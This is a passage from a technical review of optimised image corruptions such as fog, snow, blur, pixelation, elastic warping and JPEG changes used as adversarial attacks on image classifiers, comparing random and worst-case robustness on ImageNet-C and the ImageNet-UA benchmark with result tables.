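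For the transfer attacks in the last two rows, FogFool optimised the fog against three networks at once and then tested the images on the other five. On NWPU-RESISC45, it beat all seven pixel attacks on each of the five. Its one-point lead on UC Merced is weaker evidence, because the test set has only 420 images and the lead depends on AlexNet, where FogFool succeeded on 44.20% of images and the best pixel attack on 19.41%. On three of the other four networks, at least one pixel attack did better than FogFool.

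FogFool also succeeded more often than pixel attacks when the images were cleaned before classification. After JPEG compression, its success rate on ResNet-50 was 30.1%, compared with 28.1% for AutoAttack, a strong combination of pixel attacks, and 21.6% for PGD. The gap was much larger with total variation minimisation, which drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs a smoother picture. On DenseNet-121, it left FogFool with a success rate of 68.3%, compared with about 23% for AutoAttack and 24% for PGD. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* attributes the difference to the smooth structure of fog, which such filters do not remove. Some of the remaining errors may come from the dense starting fog rather than the optimised part, because the starting fog also survives the filter.

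The errors were spread unevenly across the categories. ResNet-50 tended to label the fogged UC Merced images as golf courses, while DenseNet-201 tended to label them as rivers. All the models mostly misclassified chaparral, a kind of scrubland, as forest.

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* describes an earlier cloud attack on overhead images, *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma et al., 2025), in which a small network produces the arrows for the Perlin noise. The attack searches by differential evolution, which combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. It needs no gradients from the classifier, so it suits an attacker who can only query the model. The noise generator stays in use throughout the search.

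### Snow and rain

ImageNet-C makes snow from a grid of random noise. It enlarges the grid, removes the values below a cut-off, and smears the rest into streaks at a random angle. As explained earlier, a gradient cannot turn the removed values into new flakes.

Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the cut-off in version 4 by starting with a sparse grid, which is zero except at a few random positions. A convolutional filter stamps the same small flake shape K at each of these positions. If flake j has position pⱼ and brightness zⱼ, the snow layer at pixel p is

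$$S(p) = \sum_j z_j\, K(p - p_j)$$

The attack adjusts only the values zⱼ. The gradient for one flake is the sum of the pixel gradients under it, weighted by the flake's shape.

The L2 limit lets the attack change some flakes more than others. At the middle distortion size of 15, the squares of the changes can add up to at most 225, so the attack could change 225 flakes by 1 each or 25 flakes by 3 each. Brightening a flake has no further effect once its pixels are pure white.

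The direction of the flakes could also be a latent variable if the filter's weights varied smoothly with the angle. The attack could then turn the whole snowfall towards the most harmful angle, so the perturbation set would be larger than if only brightness could vary.

In *Distracting Downpour*, the attack on motion estimation, Schmalfuss and colleagues let the particles themselves move. A motion estimator compares successive video frames, so a flake that appeared at unrelated places in two frames would not look like a falling flake. Their renderer therefore keeps each particle's path consistent between frames, and the optimisation must preserve that consistency. Attacks on the single photographs in ImageNet do not need this constraint.

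*Distracting Downpour* also covers rain, which is missing from the 15 ImageNet-C types. Hendrycks and Dietterich's closest corruption is "spatter", one of their four extras, which imitates rain or mud on a lens. *fakeWeather* (Marchisio et al., 2022) also imitates weather on the camera lens of an autonomous system. Drops on a lens stay in the same part of the picture as the camera moves, while falling rain passes through the scene, so the two need different variables.

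### Gabor noise

The Gabor attack has the same structure as Snow but stamps a different shape. A Gabor kernel is a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$g(u) = e^{-\|u\|^2/2\sigma^2}\cos(\omega\cdot u)$$

Here u is the position relative to the centre of the patch, σ sets the patch's size, and ω sets the direction and spacing of the stripes. The program applies these kernels to a sparse grid, and the attack optimises the grid's values. Overlapping patches reinforce or cancel one another, so a few values can produce varied textures. ImageNet-C does not include Gabor noise, which serves as an example of interference that a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

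### Blur

The Blur attack in version 4 mixes each pixel with a Gaussian-blurred copy of the image, using the blending formula given earlier. Its latent variables are the mixing weights, with L∞ limits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At the middle limit, at least 70% of every pixel comes from the sharp image. The weights must also stay above zero, because a negative weight would sharpen the image by exaggerating its difference from the blurred copy.

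The attack is closer to the extra Gaussian blur that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply than to motion blur, which Kaufmann and colleagues say it approximates. Its Gaussian kernel spreads each point equally in all directions, whereas a moving camera spreads each point along a line, and ImageNet-C chooses the angle of that line at random. Unlike the extra Gaussian blur, the attack can blur some areas more than others.

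True motion blur can also be differentiable. If the camera moves in a straight line during the exposure, the result is an average of shifted copies:

$$x'(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x(p + t_k v)$$

The numbers tₖ are evenly spaced from −½ to ½, and the vector v gives the length and direction of the movement. With interpolation between pixels, x′ has a gradient with respect to v. This gradient is zero at v = 0, because the effects of equal and opposite shifts cancel, so the search has to start from a nonzero v. Since v has only two components, a grid search over lengths and angles is also practical, as it was for rotations and shifts.

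Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) designed an attack with far more freedom in *Watch Out! Motion Is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*. It gives each pixel its own blur kernel and optimises the kernel weights. With 15 × 15 kernels, for example, a 224 × 224 pixel image would have more than 11 million weights. Unrestricted kernels could also rearrange the image, because a kernel that puts all its weight on one neighbour copies that neighbour. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the most prominent region of the picture as a moving object, and tune the movements of the object and the background, which can differ. The resulting blur can have a direction, unlike that of the Blur attack in version 4.

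### Pixelation and elastic warping

Pixelation in ImageNet-C shrinks the image and enlarges it again, with no random choices. The Pixel attack in version 4 divides the image into blocks, averages the colour within each, and optimises the degree of pixelation block by block. A natural way to write this for pixel i in block b is

$$x'_i = (1-\delta_b)\,x_i + \delta_b\,\bar{x}_b$$

where x̄_b is the block's average colour. The slope for δ_b is the sum over the block of each pixel's loss gradient times (x̄_b − xᵢ). These differences add up to zero within a block, so if the loss responds equally to all its pixels, the slope is zero too. Pixelating a block matters only when the classifier relies on the detail inside it. With this formula, the middle L2 limit of 5 allows the attack to pixelate 25 blocks completely or 100 blocks halfway. Ordinary pixelation treats all blocks alike.

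For elastic warping, ImageNet-C draws a random field of small shifts, which stretches some regions and squeezes others. The Elastic attack optimises such a field, V, and gives each pixel the colour found at a shifted position:

$$x'(i,j) = x\big((i,j) + V(i,j)\big)$$

The slope with respect to a shift depends on how quickly the colour changes at that point, so it is large at the edge of an object and zero in an area of uniform colour. Kaufmann and colleagues adapted the attack from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) and added a Gaussian filter over V for large images. Without the filter, neighbouring pixels could move in opposite directions and the picture would break up instead of bending.

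The limit on the warping changed between versions. Version 2 applied an L∞ limit to each component of the warping field before smoothing the field with a filter 25 pixels wide, so a limit of 2 meant that no component exceeded two pixels before smoothing. Version 4 gives L2 limits of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. If 0.25 were the length of the whole field in pixels, spreading it evenly would make each component less than a thousandth of a pixel, which could hardly affect a classifier. The unit is therefore probably a fraction of the image's width. An L2 limit also lets the attack warp one area more in exchange for warping others less, which a separate limit on each component does not.

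### JPEG compression

JPEG compression separates brightness from colour and cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. For each block, the discrete cosine transform gives 64 coefficients, each recording how much of a particular wave pattern the block contains. The program divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result. Rounding causes most of the information loss. Lower quality settings use larger divisors, so more coefficients round to zero.

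For compression, ImageNet-C lowers the quality setting as severity rises, without any random sampling. A worst-case test would use the most harmful quality setting for each image. Many encoders offer about 100 settings, so a program could try them all.

The JPEG attack in version 4 instead encodes the image, adds a change of at most ε to each coefficient, and decodes the result. Changing one coefficient adds a faint wave pattern across the whole block, so the damage can resemble compression artefacts. However, the attack adds patterns optimised to mislead the classifier, while real compression removes patterns already in the image or rounds their strength. If the encoded coefficients are whole numbers and the attack changes each by less than 0.5, saving the image again at the same quality would largely undo the attack.

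For the rounding step, Kaufmann and colleagues use ideas from *JPEG-Resistant Adversarial Images* by Shin and Song (2017), who proposed the cubic function described earlier.

Apart from rounding, the JPEG attack is close to a pixel attack in different coordinates. The cosine transform in its standard form preserves L2 length, so an L2 limit on the undivided coefficients of a greyscale image would give exactly the L2 pixel attack. The JPEG attack differs because it divides the coefficients by a table and uses an L∞ limit. Decoding multiplies each coefficient by its table entry, and the entries are generally larger for fine patterns, so the same ε allows larger changes in fine detail than in broad areas of light and dark.

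### Why optimised pixel noise becomes an Lp attack

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every colour value. The corrupted image is x′ = x + σn, where σ is the noise level and n contains one standard normal draw for each value. This formula is already differentiable, so an attack could optimise n directly. But n has a separate variable for every colour value, so the attack can reach any nearby image. The change looked like noise only because the draws were independent, and optimisation removes that independence. The result is an ordinary Lp attack, which uses x + δ with a limit on the size of δ.

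L2 is the matching norm because the noise consists of so many independent draws. A 224 × 224 image has d = 150,528 colour values, so the L2 length of the noise hardly varies between samples and stays close to σ√d, or 388σ. The worst noise of typical length is therefore the worst change allowed in an L2 attack with ε = 388σ.

A linear classifier with score w · x shows how much optimising the noise changes its effect. Random noise changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. Noise of the same length that points directly against w lowers the score by 388 times that standard deviation. At σ = 0.1, the matching L2 limit is 38.8, nearly eight times the largest L2 limit at which Kaufmann and colleagues trained models on the full ImageNet in version 4. As calculated earlier, that limit is large enough to allow a brightness change of 0.1 across an entire image.

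The same is true of shot noise, although its size depends on the brightness of each pixel. Impulse noise turns randomly chosen colour values black or white. If an attacker chooses which values to change, the test becomes a pixel attack with a limit on how many can change.

To keep the noise grainy, a researcher can fix the noise pattern n and optimise only its level in each region. The derivative of the loss with respect to a region's level is the sum, over the pixels i in that region, of nᵢ times the loss gradient at pixel i. The attack then finds the regions where this noise pattern does the most harm, much as the Snow attack brightens flakes at fixed positions.

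### The remaining attacks and their limits

Version 4 also includes eleven attacks that imitate no particular kind of weather or camera fault:

- Wood overlays concentric rings, like wood grain, and optimises the inputs to the sine function that draws them. Kaleidoscope and Polkadot, described earlier, overlay coloured shapes. Prison places grey bars over the image and changes pixels only inside the bars.
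- Glitch turns the image grey, cuts it into horizontal bars, and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Klotski cuts the image into blocks and moves each block. Whirlpool twists parts of the image.
- HSV changes hue, saturation and brightness, with a smoothing filter. Edge changes only pixels on the outlines of objects. Texture blackens the outlines and whitens the rest to an adjustable degree. Mix blends in a picture from another class.

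The table gives the norm, the three distortion sizes and the number of steps for each attack on ImageNet. The first row is the standard pixel attack, included for comparison. The next eight attacks make up UA2, the benchmark's main score, which includes snow, pixelation, warping and JPEG changes but not fog or blur.

| Attack | Norm | Low | Medium | High | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes (PGD) | L∞ | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 50 |
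| Gabor | L∞ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 100 |
| Snow | L2 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
| Pixel (pixelation) | L2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| JPEG | L∞ | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | 80 |
| Elastic | L2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Wood | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Glitch | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 90 |
| Kaleidoscope | L∞ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 90 |
| Edge | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 60 |
| FBM | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 30 |
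| Fog | L∞ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 80 |
| HSV | L∞ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Klotski | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Mix | L2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Polkadot | L2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 70 |
| Prison | L∞ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Blur | L∞ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Texture | L∞ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Whirlpool | L2 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

### Which ImageNet-C corruptions have a counterpart?

Only four of the 15 ImageNet-C types have a close counterpart among these attacks:

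| ImageNet-C type | What it draws at random | Nearest attack in version 4 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | offsets in the fog map | Fog | close |
| Snow | noise grid, streak angle | Snow | close |
| Elastic | field of shifts | Elastic | close |
| Pixelation | nothing | Pixel | close |
| JPEG | nothing | JPEG | partial: alters coefficients, not quality |
| Defocus blur | nothing | Blur | partial: Gaussian kernel, mixed with the sharp image |
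| Motion blur | angle | Blur | partial: no direction |
| Brightness | nothing | HSV | partial: also changes colour, and varies across the image |
| Gaussian noise | a value for each colour value | pixel attack | becomes an Lp attack |
| Shot noise | a value for each colour value | pixel attack | becomes an Lp attack |
| Impulse noise | which values turn black or white | pixel attack | becomes a pixel attack |
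| Glass blur | swaps between nearby pixels | none | none |
| Zoom blur | nothing | none | none |
| Frost | frost picture and its position | none | none |
| Contrast | nothing | none | none |

The four types without a counterpart are missing for different reasons. Contrast and zoom blur pose no technical difficulty. Contrast depends on one number, the factor by which every pixel moves towards or away from the average. Zoom blur averages copies of the image at slightly different magnifications, so its main variable is the range of magnifications. A researcher could find the worst setting for either by trying a few dozen values, without gradients. A gradient attack becomes useful only if the contrast or zoom may vary across the image, which would make it a new corruption.

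Glass blur and frost are harder to make differentiable because of the discrete choices described earlier. A smooth field of shifts could replace the pixel swaps in glass blur, but the result would look more like elastic warping. A researcher could generate frost from a formula, as the Fog attack does with fog, instead of cutting it from one of five photographs. The attack could then adjust the ice crystals themselves, but someone would first have to write a formula that produces convincing frost.

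## How do the measured results change when corruptions are optimised?

Optimised corruptions reduce accuracy much more than random ones do, and the models that perform best differ between the two. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues present in version 4 of their paper (October 2023). The models tested on it date from 2023 or earlier.

### The UA2 score

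UA2 stands for Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy. "Unforeseen" refers to a rule of the benchmark: nobody may use the test attacks to train or design the model being tested. For a classifier f, the score is

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

where Acc is the share of images that f still labels correctly after attack A has run with distortion size ε_A. The eight attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. Kaufmann and colleagues chose them because they differ from one another and work against models of many sizes. The other eleven attacks are for tuning defences and for fuller tests.

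Unlike the mCE, UA2 is an accuracy, so higher is better, and it uses no reference model. All eight attacks have equal weight, so a drop of eight points on one attack lowers UA2 by one point.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compute an average-case score on the same eight corruptions. They draw the latent variables at random instead of optimising them, then average the eight accuracies as before.

### How far accuracy falls

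An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, but only 55.2% when the corruptions are random and 1.6% when they are optimised. Random corruption lowers its accuracy by 20.9 percentage points, and optimisation lowers it by another 53.6. People were affected far less, picking the right label for 95.4% of clean images and about 91% of attacked ones in the human study.

Kaufmann and colleagues reported results for each attack in a smaller test on 1,000 images, which they ran to study transfer attacks. ResNet-50's clean accuracy on these images was 75.2%. The last column gives its accuracies in the main results for comparison.

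| Attack | Unoptimised, 1,000 images | Optimised, 1,000 images | Optimised, main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Snow | 74.8% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Elastic | 62.8% | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 30.8% | 6.3% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 30.4% | 0.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 56.4% | 13.2% | 1.6% |

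Random snow lowered the model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or four images in 1,000, while optimised snow lowered it by 72. The JPEG and Pixel corruptions show the same pattern.

Kaleidoscope's random polygons alone reduced accuracy to 6.3%, and optimising their colours lowered it by only two more percentage points. Kaleidoscope also accounts for almost half of the average accuracy loss under unoptimised corruptions. Without it, ResNet-50's mean accuracy under those corruptions would be 63.6%.

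However, the effect of random polygons depends heavily on the model. For two models, most of the accuracy loss came from optimising the polygons. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a newer convolutional network, had 60.7% accuracy with random polygons and 3.5% after optimisation. The accuracy of ViT-small, a vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches), fell from 47.7% to 4.7%.

### Two different scores for the same model

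ResNet-50's optimised score is 13.2% in the small test but 1.6% in the main results, a gap too large to be chance. With 1,000 images, the standard error is at most 1.6 points for each attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the attacks with five random seeds, ResNet-50's UA2 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

The cause of the difference is unclear, and version 4 does not explain it. A weaker search in the small test, for example one with fewer steps, would raise the optimised score without changing the unoptimised score, which fits the nearly equal unoptimised scores of 56.4% and 55.2%. But a weaker search should also have raised the other models' scores, and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny scored 12.2% in the small test, not far above the 9.8% in the main results for a ConvNeXt-V2 of the same size.

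For ResNet-50's overall score, 1.6% is the better figure because it comes from the benchmark's standard results. The small test is still useful for comparing attacks. In both sets of results, accuracy is close to zero under JPEG, Snow, Pixel and Kaleidoscope, but the two sets differ in how much accuracy remains under Gabor, Wood and Elastic.

### What a comparison at matched severity would need

The random snow in version 4 is much milder than the snow in ImageNet-C. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets only 32.5% of snowy ImageNet-C images right, averaged over the five severities. The fall from 74.8% to 3.1% may therefore come partly from the attack making the snow heavier, as well as from it brightening the flakes that do the most harm.

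How much heavier the snow becomes during optimisation depends on where the search starts. Kaufmann and colleagues state that the latent variables start at random values, but they don't state how large these values are. If the starting values used only a tenth of the distortion limit, for example, the "unoptimised" picture would contain hardly any snow.

A fair comparison would keep the flake positions and the amount of snow the same. One way is to take the brightness values the attack found and shuffle them among the flakes. The shuffled snow has the same number of bright and faint flakes, and its latent variables have the same L2 norm, but the bright flakes no longer fall where they harm classification most. Comparing random with shuffled snow would measure the effect of heavier snow, and comparing shuffled with optimised snow would measure the effect of choosing which flakes to brighten.

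Shuffling is a suitable control for attacks whose variables are interchangeable, but it would break the similarity between neighbouring shifts that Elastic requires. A random field of shifts with the same smoothing and L2 size would be a better control for Elastic. Kaleidoscope needs little correction on ResNet-50 because the random polygons are already severe.

Some earlier results come closer to a matched comparison. Engstrom and colleagues used the same range for random and worst-case rotations and shifts, and FogFool's random and optimised fog had the same density. In both cases, optimisation itself had a large effect.

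Rusak and colleagues compared Gaussian and uniform noise with noise optimised to fool a classifier. They trained a small network to generate the noise that most harms a ResNet-50, but made it draw the noise for each pixel independently, so only the distribution is optimised and the result still looks like grain. For each test image, they increased the noise until the classifier made an error. The median L2 size needed was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 16.2 for the learned noise. Optimising the distribution therefore reduced the required noise by more than half, even though the generator could not target particular parts of an image.

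### How the ranking changes

Kaufmann and colleagues compare six versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and on their own corruptions. Three were trained on altered images (data augmentation). AugMix mixes several altered copies of a picture, DeepAugment passes pictures through an image-processing network with deliberately damaged settings, and Mixup blends pairs of pictures. Two other versions were trained with Lp adversarial training.

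| ResNet-50 version | mCE (lower is better) | Unoptimised score | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7% | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1% | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2% | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2 adversarial training, ε = 5 | 89.0% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The two adversarially trained models come last on ImageNet-C and on the unoptimised corruptions, but first on the optimised ones. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures order the models identically and −1 when they order them in reverse. With the models ranked from best to worst on each measure, the correlation is 0.89 between the mCE and the unoptimised score, and −0.66 between the mCE and UA2.

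ImageNet-C and UA2 also contain different types of corruption, which alone could affect the ranking. The unoptimised score and UA2 use the same eight types, and their correlation is −0.54, so most of the reversal remains when the types stay the same.

Six models are too few to establish more than a direction. Random orderings would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.66 about 18% of the time. The reversal also depends entirely on the two adversarially trained models. Among the other four, the correlation between the mCE and UA2 is 0.2.

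The caption to these results in version 4 says that ImageNet-C performance correlates with performance on the optimised attacks, while the main text says it correlates with performance on the non-optimised versions. The results match the main text, so the caption is probably a mistake.

The test on 1,000 images included one adversarially trained model of a different design, a transformer called Swin-small. It was third of four under unoptimised corruptions and first under optimised ones:

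| Model | Clean | Unoptimised | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 69.2% | 6.5% |
| Swin-small, L∞ adversarial training | 71.1% | 58.2% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 56.4% | 13.2% |

ResNet-50's second place under optimised corruptions rests on the unexplained 13.2%. With 1.6%, it would be last.

### Why adversarially trained models move up

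Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and this loss matters more when the corruption is mild. In version 4, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 73% of its clean accuracy under unoptimised corruptions, compared with 77% for the L2-trained model and 75% for the L∞-trained model. The adversarially trained models withstand these corruptions slightly better, but their clean accuracy is about 20 points lower, so their accuracy under corruption is lower too.

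Under optimised corruptions, the ordinary model keeps 2% of its clean accuracy, compared with 25% for the L2-trained model and 18% for the L∞-trained one. The L2- and L∞-trained models are therefore more accurate than the ordinary model under these corruptions, even though their clean accuracy is lower.

Kaufmann and colleagues had already proposed this explanation in version 1 of their paper (August 2019). They trained ResNet-50s on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against various attacks, then tested them on the matching part of ImageNet-C, with all 19 corruption types. Training against small distortions generally raised average accuracy on these corruptions, but training against larger ones often lowered it, largely because accuracy on clean images fell.

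Training against larger distortions can raise a model's score on the optimised form of a corruption while lowering its score on the random form. As the JPEG distortions in training grew larger, the models withstood the optimised JPEG attack better but classified images with ordinary JPEG compression less accurately, though still more accurately than a normally trained model did. Training against large elastic distortions also began to reduce accuracy under random elastic stretching.

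### Noise: average and worst case are closely linked

For Gaussian noise, mathematics connects the two kinds of robustness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier. Let d be the L2 distance from an image to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. Noise of level σ has a component in that direction, which is a normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ. The classifier fails when this number exceeds d, so its error rate μ in noise is

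$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{or}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Then d = 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the noise has a typical L2 size of 38.8, so an optimised change less than a hundredth as large as the noise is enough to cause an error.

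Ford and colleagues found that neural networks come close to this relationship, even though they are not linear. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell near the linear prediction. In one example, the network Inception v3 labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and PGD found a miniature-poodle error at 0.189. The noisy copies were typically at a distance of 31.4.

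A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies to every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier has an error rate μ below one half in noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Unlike the earlier formula, which concerns changes to the clean image, the theorem concerns small changes to the noisy copies. A classifier therefore cannot withstand optimised changes to noisy images unless its error rate in random noise is very low. For example, at σ = 0.6 the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the median distance to an error to reach 5.

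Because of this link, Ford and colleagues expected adversarial training to improve accuracy under noise too. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten categories, using its version of the common corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise from 59.3% to 82.8%, and average accuracy over all the corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%.

An exception was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where an adversarially trained model was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained model's highly nonlinear behaviour. It appears to have learned to apply a brightness threshold, which removes small changes to the image but does not help with larger noise.

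### Fog and contrast: robustness can move in opposite directions

Even on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Under the most severe fog, the ordinary model was 76.6% accurate and the adversarially trained model was 44.2% accurate. At the lowest contrast, the figures were 85.7% and 55.3%.

Ford and colleagues had no suitable adversarially trained model for ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues tested two the following year, a ResNet-50 and a larger ResNet-152 with an added denoising layer, and compared them with ordinary models:

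| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 types | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Snow | 32.5% | 24.4% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| JPEG | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |

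Adversarial training lowered both networks' scores by about ten points on average, with fog and contrast accounting for roughly half of that loss. Both networks improved on pixelation.

Lower clean accuracy cannot explain the results for fog. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was about 15 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images (60.5% compared with 75.2%), but 40 points less accurate in fog.

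A more likely reason is that fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. If contrast falls to a tenth, an edge with a brightness difference of 0.3 drops to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. A model trained against L∞ changes of 8/255 has learned to ignore differences this small, because the attack could create or erase them, but at low contrast they may be the only differences left.

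UA2 contains neither fog nor contrast, so it does not test the adversarially trained models on their two worst ImageNet-C corruption types. Optimised fog might well be difficult for them too. In version 1, Kaufmann and colleagues could get a high score against their Fog attack only by training on it directly. The ranking under optimised corruptions therefore depends partly on which corruptions the benchmark includes.

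The format of the test images also affects the results. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 trained on noisy images against ImageNet-C's most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory but 10% accurate on the published JPEG files, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Average-case scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same files.

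### The strongest models of 2023

The ten models below include the best performers in version 4. DINOv2 learned from a large, selected collection of unlabelled images. The L∞ column shows accuracy under an ordinary pixel attack at 4/255, and the last column shows which of the eight UA2 attacks lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | Clean | L∞ | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |
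| ViT-base, L∞ adversarial training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ adversarial training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, L2 adversarial training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
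| ResNet-50, L∞ adversarial training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix augmentation | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 0.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |

Even the best model misclassified nearly three quarters of the attacked images. DINOv2's worst-case accuracy may be lower than measured, since a stronger pixel attack reduced its L∞ accuracy to zero.

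UA2 measures more than resistance to pixel attacks. The two ConvNeXt-V2 models and Swin-base have no measurable L∞ robustness, yet they have higher UA2 scores than both adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ordinary progress in computer vision has produced some of this robustness. For instance, the medium-sized ConvNeXt-V2 has a UA2 of 14.9%, compared with 9.7% for its predecessor of the same size, although its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points higher.

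Models with similar UA2 scores can have very different weaknesses. DINOv2 kept 46.2% accuracy under Kaleidoscope, while the adversarially trained ViT-base kept 8.1%. Under JPEG, DINOv2 kept 14.3% and ViT-base kept 52.6%. A user who expects one particular kind of corruption would learn more from the accuracy under that corruption than from UA2.

The stricter score mentioned earlier, in which the attacker also chooses the corruption type, cannot exceed the figure in the last column. ConvNeXt-V2-large would score 0%, although its UA2 is 19.2%.

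### Evidence on models from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies cover newer models, but two of them measure something closer to average-case robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R (a set of artistic renditions). They call all of these "attacks", but none uses the model's gradients.

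Their measure is the attack success rate, as in the FogFool tests, so a lower figure means a more robust model. DINOv2's largest version did best, with an average of 10.3%. Across all models, the fitted relationship with the number of training images x was

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x$$

which gives about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. Larger datasets tend to go with larger models, so this line doesn't isolate the effect of data. Model size had a stronger relationship with robustness: a tenfold increase went with a success rate about 13 points lower.

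DINOv2 also had the highest UA2 in 2023, so the two kinds of test agree on this point. But the 2025 study cannot show whether the newer models would keep their rankings under optimised corruptions. In version 4, the ranking changed most when the comparison included adversarially trained models.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests the average-case robustness of five models that answer written questions about images, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B, under random glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. On multiple-choice questions from French driving-theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. With 1,000 questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

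On NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of questions about objects in street scenes, glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. Fog had much less effect. Four of the models lost between 1.5 and 2.8 points, and DriveFusionQA-4B, a model made for driving questions, gained 2.4. This gain may be due to chance, or the model may rely more on the wording of the question than on the picture.

The driving models' small losses to random fog do not guarantee that they would withstand optimised fog. ResNet-50 lost less than half a point to random snow in version 4, but almost all its accuracy to optimised snow. A similar test of the driving models would search for the fog pattern that most often turns a correct answer into a wrong one, keeping the opacity in the same range as in the random test.

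## How do we know whether the attack found the worst case?

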